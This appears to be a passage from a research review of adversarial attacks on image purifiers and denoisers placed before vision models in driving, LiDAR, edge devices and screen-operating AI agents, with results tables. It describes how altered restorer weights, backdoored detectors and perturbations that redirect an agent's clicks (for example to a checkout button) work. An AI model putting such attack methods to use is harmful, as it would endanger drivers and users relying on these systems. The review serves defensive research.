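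Finding the preprocessing settings of models hosted by Hugging Face took an average of 52 queries for cropping, 70 for JPEG quality and 632 for arbitrary resizing. Limiting the search to resizing operations that developers commonly use reduced the last figure to about 49. Developers therefore can't rely on these settings staying secret if their system allows a few hundred queries.

They didn't try to identify a learned denoiser, and the SwinIR result assumes the attacker already knows which one the system uses. The same approach might work for a fixed denoiser if the attacker has a list of likely published models. It would be harder with DiffPure, which adds new noise on each run and can therefore change the label of a borderline image even when the attacker submits the same image again.

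Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to identify the target's preprocessing. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) varies the preprocessing while computing the perturbation, so that the perturbation depends less on which face detector the target uses. This made attacks transfer better to systems with other face detectors, but slightly weakened them when the attacker had guessed the detector correctly.

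### Training the restorer against attacks

Of the possible defences, adversarial training of the restorer has the most direct evidence. Yan and colleagues train a denoiser on a noisy image y, its attacked version y′ and the clean original x, with the loss

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\lVert f(y)-x\rVert_2^2+\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\lVert f(y)-f(y')\rVert_2^2$$

The first term rewards accurate denoising, and the second penalises differences between the two outputs. In the test with 25 levels of noise, this raised PSNR under the 7-level attack from 23.12 to 25.32. PSNR with purely random noise fell slightly, from 29.16 to 28.88.

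The training also helped with real camera noise, although the denoiser had seen only synthetic noise. On smartphone photographs, it raised PSNR from 27.20 with ordinary training to 33.44, close to the 33.50 of a denoiser trained on real pairs of noisy and clean photographs. This improvement may be a better reason to use the method than its security, which was tested with an attack of only five steps. The NAFNet results show that a short attack can make a restorer look more robust than it is.

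Training the restorer on ready-made attacked images isn't enough if the attacker can target the restorer too. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) measured an average distance of 7.51 between attacked images and their originals, which grew to 18.68 after preprocessing. It therefore recommends training against attacks on the whole pipeline. *Robust Real-World Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) trains a super-resolution network on attacks against its output, but not on attacks against the separate classifier it uses to recognise attacked images, so an attacker who fools that classifier might get around the defence.

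### Checking the weights and comparing predictions

Adversarial training doesn't protect a user who downloads weights that somebody has already altered. A cryptographic hash or signature can confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, which would expose a file swapped in a repository. It can't show whether the publisher, or a contractor earlier in the chain, trained the model maliciously. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues suggest testing whether fine-tuning on clean data removes the hidden behaviour, but their study doesn't test this or any other defence.

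Another possible check is to run the perception model with and without the restorer and look for disagreement. If the classifier labels the low-resolution image a war plane but the enlarged image a tractor trailer, the restorer is an obvious suspect. Neither AdvSR study tests this check. It would also raise many false alarms where restoration is most useful. In Adamenko and colleagues' licence-plate tests, restoration raised character accuracy at the steepest angles by 57.5 percentage points, so the two readings must disagree on at least 57.5% of characters even when nobody has tampered with the restorer.

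Matching predictions with and without the restorer don't prove that an image is safe either. From the error rates of the pixel-based attack by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, we calculate that at least 51% of the images were misclassified both with DiffPure and without it. An attacker who aims for a particular wrong label could try to make the two predictions match. Comparing the suspect restorer with one from a different source might cause fewer false alarms, because two restorers that haven't been tampered with should usually help with the same images.

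### One denoiser in front of many models

Sharing a pretrained denoiser saves work, but it gives the systems that use it a common weakness. If its weights are public, an attacker can prepare perturbations without access to any of those systems. The rain-removal attacks harmed both segmentation and pedestrian detection, although the attacker had used neither task's model.

Choi and colleagues also found single perturbations that damaged the enlarged versions of many images. These were only slightly less effective than perturbations computed for each image, but they were tested on the same images used to find them, so the results may overstate how well they would work on new ones. Perturbations computed for one restorer varied in how well they worked on others. Those computed for a small version of EDSR reduced ESRGAN's PSNR to 15.15 but left CARN-M's at 33.62, where the damage would be hard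 to see. Using different restorers in different products could therefore limit the damage from one attack, though not reliably.

Altered weights would reach every product that installs the same file. AdvSR trains its restorer against one classifier, so other classifiers behind it might not make the same mistake. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues leave this question for future work. Randomized smoothing wouldn't solve the problem, because its guarantee covers only changes to the image. With a tampered denoiser, the system could still certify the wrong label.

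## Do the gains carry over to deployed vision systems?

Denoising can help driving and other deployed vision systems when the attacker ignores the denoiser. There is much less evidence about attackers who take it into account. In the test closest to real use, a diffusion purifier removed most of the error that attacks caused at short range in a driver-assistance network, but it took one to two seconds per image.

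### OpenPilot and stop signs

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked two perception models in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. One was Supercombo, the neural network in comma.ai's production driver-assistance system OpenPilot, whose outputs include the estimated distance to the car ahead. The other was a YOLOv8 model that detects only stop signs. Both tests used recorded images and involved no on-road driving.

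The attacks vary in how closely they target the model. Gaussian noise doesn't target it. FGSM takes a single gradient step, and Auto-PGD takes many steps of adjustable size. CAP-Attack updates a patch on the car ahead from frame to frame, while RP2 computes a stop-sign pattern meant to still work when printed and seen from different viewpoints. In the distance test, the attacks change only the part of the image that shows the car ahead.

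Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of simple image processing: a median filter, reduced colour depth, and random changes such as resizing, padding and added noise. They also tried DiffPIR, a restorer that alternates diffusion denoising with steps that pull the result back towards the input, much as guided purifiers do. The next table gives the average error in metres, relative to the model's own estimate on the unattacked frame. A positive error means the car ahead seems too far away.

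| Attack | Distance to car | No defence | Median filter | Random changes | Reduced colour depth | DiffPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0–20 m | 0.30 | −0.02 | 4.51 | 1.66 | −1.06 |
| Gaussian noise | 60–80 m | 0.14 | −1.89 | −24.18 | −2.57 | −5.27 |
| FGSM | 0–20 m | 18.34 | 17.60 | 4.62 | 19.47 | 6.60 |
| FGSM | 60–80 m | 4.65 | 1.02 | −21.99 | −0.89 | −5.03 |
| Auto-PGD | 0–20 m | 34.45 | 25.57 | 5.04 | 28.87 | 4.98 |
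| Auto-PGD | 60–80 m | 8.49 | 2.20 | −21.25 | 0.94 | −3.77 |
| CAP-Attack | 0–20 m | 29.62 | 25.55 | 4.73 | 28.17 | 8.42 |
| CAP-Attack | 60–80 m | 6.83 | 1.98 | −21.38 | 0.64 | −4.08 |

At short range, where the attacks do the most harm, DiffPIR removes 64% to 86% of the average error. The remaining error of 5 to 8 metres is large when the car ahead is less than 20 metres away. Positive and negative errors cancel in these averages, so individual errors may be larger.

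The random changes look about as good as DiffPIR at short range. But with or without a targeted attack, the estimated distance to the car is about 5 metres too long at short range and more than 20 metres too short at long range. The random changes seem to shift every estimate towards a middle distance instead of removing the perturbation.

Chen and colleagues give no results for DiffPIR or the simple image processing on clean frames. Their results for frames with Gaussian noise are the nearest substitute, because the noise alone moved the average distance estimate by at most 0.3 metres. After DiffPIR processed these frames, distant cars were estimated to be 5.27 metres too close. Purifying clean frames would therefore probably make the distance estimates worse, which might cause unnecessary braking.

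DiffPIR did better on stop signs. The table gives mAP in per cent at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The last column shows results for a detector that Chen and colleagues retrained on a mixture of attacked images.

| Attack | No defence | Median filter | Random changes | Reduced colour depth | DiffPIR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 70.5 | 94.6 | 83.0 | 70.2 | 99.5 | 90.6 |
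| FGSM | 72.7 | 85.5 | 75.6 | 74.0 | 97.8 | 88.6 |
| Auto-PGD | 95.1 | 98.8 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 99.5 | 87.9 |
| RP2 | 89.0 | 89.5 | 87.4 | 89.0 | 93.7 | 82.0 |

DiffPIR has the highest score in every row, but the attacks were fairly weak. Random noise lowered the undefended detector's mAP far more than Auto-PGD did, although Auto-PGD is designed to find the most damaging change. Chen and colleagues do not describe any attack computed through a defence, so all of these are transfer results. An attacker who included DiffPIR in the computation could do much better, as attacks with exact gradients did against the guided purifier GDMP.

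For distance estimation, adversarial training was about as effective as DiffPIR at short range. It reduced the Auto-PGD error to 5.84 metres and the CAP-Attack error to 4.89 metres, with no extra processing per frame. But retraining made the model place distant cars 43 metres too close under Gaussian noise.

### What fits into 33 milliseconds

At 30 frames per second, the purifier and the perception model have to share 33 milliseconds per frame. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a small YOLO detector at 66.9 frames per second on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer for vehicles and robots. At that speed, the detector takes about 15 milliseconds per frame, which leaves 18 for a purifier. DiffPIR, which takes one to two seconds, would have to run 55 to 110 times faster.

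DiffPure is even further from the target. Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100, or about 28 milliseconds per step if it ran its usual 150 steps. The remaining 18 milliseconds wouldn't cover one step. Wu and colleagues also cite a looser deadline of 100 milliseconds for perception in driving, which would leave time for three steps on the H100, a much faster device than a Jetson.

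More graphics cards would let a system purify several frames at once, but with DiffPIR each result would still arrive one to two seconds late. A car at 40 km/h travels 11 to 22 metres in that time.

Higher resolution makes the problem worse, because the computation in a convolutional denoiser grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Wu and colleagues' detector takes images of 640 by 640 pixels, which have about eight times as many pixels as a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture and 400 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. Shrinking the frame first would save time, but distant signs and pedestrians would lose detail that the detector needs.

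Even simple preprocessing can be too slow. Chen and colleagues' image processing took about 20 milliseconds per frame. Wu and colleagues found that JPEG compression and detection together took 6.7 times as long as detection alone, because the compression ran on the main processor. On the Jetson, the same ratio would mean about 100 milliseconds.

One-step purifiers, such as the single-step version of ADBM, are more realistic candidates for deployment, but ADBM's robustness on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to detection in large frames.

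### Detection and LiDAR segmentation

A detector has to place a box accurately as well as name the object, so blur that barely affects a classifier can make a detector less accurate. Suppose a detector finds a car 20 pixels wide but places the box 3 pixels too far left. The predicted and true boxes share 17 columns and together cover 23, so their overlap is 0.74. The box counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

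Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) put a small autoencoder in front of YOLOv5 in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*. They added Perlin noise, a smooth pattern from computer graphics, to 999 COCO pictures with vehicles.

| Input to the detector | mAP, average over thresholds | mAP at 0.5 | mAP at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
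| With Perlin noise | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
| With Perlin noise, after the autoencoder | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

The autoencoder recovers about 5% of the lost mAP. Although it helps at the loose threshold, it makes results worse at the strict one, which Song, Kim and colleagues attribute to lost detail. Their autoencoder is a weak example of its kind because it has only one encoding layer and they trained it to reproduce clean pictures, so it never learned to remove noise. The attack was also weak, because the noise pattern doesn't depend on the detector's gradients. They acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who know about the autoencoder.

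LiDAR offers a more encouraging example, at least for processing cost. A LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser pulses, and many systems arrange the measurements as a range image, in which each pixel holds a distance. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, designed a purifier called DU-AP for these images. Given an attacked range image Y_in, it looks for a cleaner image Y that minimises

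$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Y_{\text{in}}-Y\rVert^2+\lambda R(Y)+\mu\lVert\nabla_h Y\rVert^2$$

The first term keeps Y close to the input. R penalises patterns that are unusual in range images, and the last term penalises abrupt changes between horizontal neighbours. DU-AP approximates the solution in five rounds, each with one gradient step and one pass through a small convolutional network that replaces R.

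The table gives intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions, on scans from a campus. ATOP combines adversarial training with a generative adversarial network that purifies the input.

| Defence | Perturbation limit 3 | Limit 6 | Limit 9 | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.527 | none |
| None | 0.398 | 0.365 | 0.344 | none |
| Adversarial training | 0.449 | 0.431 | 0.432 | none |
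| ATOP | 0.458 | 0.445 | 0.438 | 5 million |
| DU-AP | 0.471 | 0.460 | 0.451 | 0.05 million |

We calculate that DU-AP recovers between 57% and 59% of the lost IoU. It adds about 1% to the segmenter's 4 million parameters, so a purifier for a narrow type of data can be very small. However, Gkillas and colleagues computed the attacks on the segmenter alone. DU-AP consists of differentiable steps, so an attacker could easily include it in the attack computation, as Athalye and Carlini did with the U-Net denoiser.

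The attack in the table also assumes that the attacker can edit the range image directly. When Gkillas and colleagues instead moved the measured points in three dimensions and then made the range image, IoU fell to 0.444, compared with 0.365 for a direct attack. An attacker outside the car would probably find it harder still, because they would have to change what the sensor measures. Gkillas and colleagues also installed DU-AP on a demonstration vehicle with a Jetson Orin computer and a 16-channel LiDAR (the benchmark sensors have 40 and 64 channels), and report that it operated accurately.

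### Small networks for edge devices

Cameras, drones and other edge devices often use small classifiers such as MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, which save computation by filtering each internal channel separately before mixing the channels. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preprocessing protects these small classifiers as well as it protects the larger ResNet50. The study used six simple methods and no learned denoiser.

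The test set had 500 images that all three classifiers labelled correctly. FGSM changed the labels of 90.8% to 100% of them, even at the smallest perturbation. The table shows the percentage of successfully attacked images that regained their correct label after preprocessing. The last column gives EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean images, which was 100% without preprocessing.

| Preprocessing | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 | EfficientNetB0, clean |
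|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit colour depth | 52.2 | 16.3 | 0.2 | 57.0 |
| Blur, then JPEG | 31.2 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 |
| Strong Gaussian blur | 29.1 | 17.6 | 0.4 | 63.2 |
| Median filter, 5 by 5 | 22.1 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 55.2 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1 | 18.3 | 0.6 | 80.4 |
| Shrink by half and enlarge | 15.7 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 73.4 |

Mukta and colleagues conclude that preprocessing fails on this family of small networks because of their structure. The results for MobileNetV2 are moderate evidence that a defence can work less well on a small network, but three classifiers are too few to identify the cause.

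The EfficientNetB0 results may come from a fault in the experiment. The attacked images had a PSNR of 4.56 dB at every perturbation size, or a typical error of about 150 levels out of 255, even though the smallest perturbation should change colour values by less than one level. Mukta and colleagues attribute the figure to the network's internal scaling and exclude it from their comparison of image quality. But if wrongly scaled images also reached the classifier, that would explain why it failed on nearly all of them, whatever the perturbation size or the preprocessing.

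They also propose using preprocessing to detect attacks. The system would classify each image with and without preprocessing and reject it if the two outputs differ by more than a threshold. In their own tests, reducing the colour depth to 4 bits changed the label of 43% of clean images, so the rule could reject many harmless ones. They haven't yet measured the false alarm rate.

JPEG compression added little processing time in this test, taking 0.74 milliseconds per image compared with 390 for MobileNetV2. But these times were measured on a cloud computer without a graphics card, so they don't show how long either would take on an edge device.

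### Printed patches

The usual pixel limit of 4/255 or 8/255 assumes that the attacker can edit the digital image. An attacker beside the road can't do that, but can stick a printed patch on a sign. The patch covers a small part of the image and may change those pixels by any amount.

Wu and colleagues argue that purification is a poor defence against patches because purifiers rely on fixed assumptions about what a patch looks like. They tested several purifiers on a small YOLO detector. LGS smooths areas where brightness changes abruptly, Jedi locates areas with irregular texture, and SAC uses a U-Net to find patches and fill them in. Their own defence, AdROD, generates ten slightly different detectors for each frame, gives each a differently scrambled copy of the image, and combines the detections. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, meaning the detector missed the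 object, mislabelled it or placed the box badly.

| Target and patch | No defence | JPEG | LGS | SAC | Jedi | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv patch | 72.8 | 75.1 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 65.5 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Stop sign, smooth SysAdv patch | 37.5 | 36.0 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 48.3 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| Person, square patch | 58.7 | 56.7 | 29.8 | 12.4 | 33.2 | 64.6 | 8.8 |
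| Traffic light, smaller patch | 44.3 | 42.4 | 16.7 | 5.7 | 26.1 | 23.4 | 9.6 |
| Car, patch in fixed position | 91.3 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 61.4 | 24.7 |

SAC works very well on the traffic light but has no effect on either stop-sign patch. LGS and Jedi make the smooth patch more effective, although it is a weaker attack without a defense. LGS also lowers mAP on clean COCO images from 56.2% to 47.2%. Adversarial training works best on the kind of object used in training and does not help when the object is a person.

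All the patches in the table were computed on the undefended detector, so these purifiers often fail even when the attacker ignores them. Wu and colleagues tried adaptive attacks only against AdROD, where the success rate for the SysAdv patch rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. A better attack may exist, because patches optimised against ten generated detectors instead of two were less effective even against the undefended detector (22.2% compared with 62.1%), which suggests that the optimisation worked poorly.

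Neither Wu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested a diffusion purifier on printed patches with an adaptive attack. Purification may have difficulty with printed patches even when the attack isn't adaptive. At DiffPure's usual ImageNet depth, the noise has a standard deviation of about 64 levels relative to the image's full contrast. This noise hides a perturbation of 4 levels, but the light and dark areas of a printed patch can differ by 200 levels over hundreds of neighbouring pixels. The patch therefore stays visible, and the diffusion model may redraw it as part of the scene.

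*ODPure* (2026) gives indirect support for this. It tests a defence for backdoored detectors, which an attacker has trained to fail when a trigger object appears. The defence corrupts the image and reconstructs it with a generative model before detection. When the trigger was a Poké Ball toy, the defence raised a YOLO detector's mAP on COCO from 1.7% to 51.2%. The attack still succeeded in 31.1% of cases, probably because the reconstruction preserved what was left of the ball as a real object.

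Results with patches also depend heavily on the camera. Wu and colleagues printed a SysAdv patch, attached it to a stop sign on a private road, and drove towards it from 20 metres away. The undefended detector reliably detected the sign beyond 12 metres but missed it in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. With AdROD's continuous mode, the attack succeeded in only 2.5% of frames on average. In a third-party security challenge, where a camera with a wider view made the sign appear smaller, AdROD let 22% to 31% of the attacks through, about ten times the rate in the first test.

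### Models that operate computer screens

Some AI systems operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) attacks two such models, OS-Atlas and UGround, which write the click position as numbers between 0 and 1,000. Changing the first digit of a three-digit number moves the click much further than changing the last one, so the attack concentrates on the digits that move the click furthest. In one example, it moves a click from a quantity field to the checkout button.

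The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Ran and Zhao then applied JPEG compression or a slight blur to the attacked screenshots.

| Model and measure | No preprocessing | JPEG, quality 75 | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, correct clicks without an attack | 84.2 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| OS-Atlas, attacks that cause a wrong click | 75.1 | 19.6 | 20.9 |
| OS-Atlas, attacks that hit the chosen target | 44.9 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
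| UGround, correct clicks without an attack | 88.3 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| UGround, attacks that cause a wrong click | 72.9 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| UGround, attacks that hit the chosen target | 62.7 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

Both methods stop most of the attacks but lower accuracy on clean screenshots by one to five points. Some of the remaining wrong clicks probably come from the preprocessing itself. The attacker in these tests ignored the preprocessing, and Ran and Zhao say the results don't establish robustness against an attacker who accounts for it.

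*DRIFT* (2026) tests JPEG compression at quality 50 against a patch attack on models that control robots. The attack succeeded in 2% of cases when it ignored the compression, and in 28.7% when the attacker computed the patch with the compression included. The second rate is still much lower than the rate without compression, so JPEG gave some protection, but far less than it appeared to give against the first attack.

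The patch also survived mild compression better than the screen attacks did. At quality 75 and above, attacks designed without accounting for compression still succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases in two of the four groups of robot tasks. The tasks and success measures differ, but the result fits the expectation that large, high-contrast patches are harder to remove than small changes spread over the whole image.

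### From single frames to driving

Missing a sign in one frame doesn't always matter to a car, because it may detect the sign in the next. Video can also reveal an attack. AdROD has a mode that uses less computation by tracking each object and starting the extra detectors only when an object suddenly disappears for three frames. Under attack on the private road, this mode ran at 13.9 frames per second and let through 5.8% of attacks, compared with 5.4 frames per second and 2.5% for the continuous mode. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) combined reduced colour depth and smoothing with other defences and a vote across video frames. Attack success fell from 37.4% to 18.2%, but it is unclear how much the preprocessing contributed because several things changed at once.

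The most informative tests are closed-loop, meaning the perception model's output controls the vehicle and so affects what the camera sees next. Wu and colleagues used the CARLA driving simulator to test whether a car stops at a stop sign with a SysAdv patch. The car brakes once it detects the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive.

Without a defence, the car missed more stops as its speed increased. At 40 km/h, it missed over half of them in the version of the test where the patch was closer in brightness to its surroundings. With AdROD in either mode, the car missed no stops at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it still missed none in the continuous mode, but it missed a few in the mode that uses less computation, because it passed the sign before the system had tracked the sign for long enough. It missed more in that mode when the perception rate was cut from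 20 frames per second to between 5 and 10.

DiffPIR would purify only 0.5 to 1 frames per second. If it processed one frame at a time, a car that needed three purified frames before braking would wait 3 to 6 seconds, travelling 33 to 67 metres at 40 km/h. This delay could make the car miss the stop even if the purifier restored every frame perfectly.

In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues attacked two complete driving agents in the CARLA simulator. They simulated sound waves that shake the camera and blur its images, electromagnetic interference that distorts the images, and a digital attack that adds ghost objects. The agents' driving scores fell by up to 99%. The paper's defence is a network that detects attacks, so the results don't show whether denoising would prevent this harm. Denoising may not help much against the blur attack, since DDA hardly improved recognition of ImageNet images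 with motion blur.

None of these studies includes a field trial of a diffusion purifier. Chen and colleagues tested theirs on recorded images, and Wu and colleagues used other defences on the road. Gkillas and colleagues did install a purifier in a vehicle, but it is a small network for LiDAR, so we can infer little from its speed and accuracy about a diffusion model that cleans camera images.
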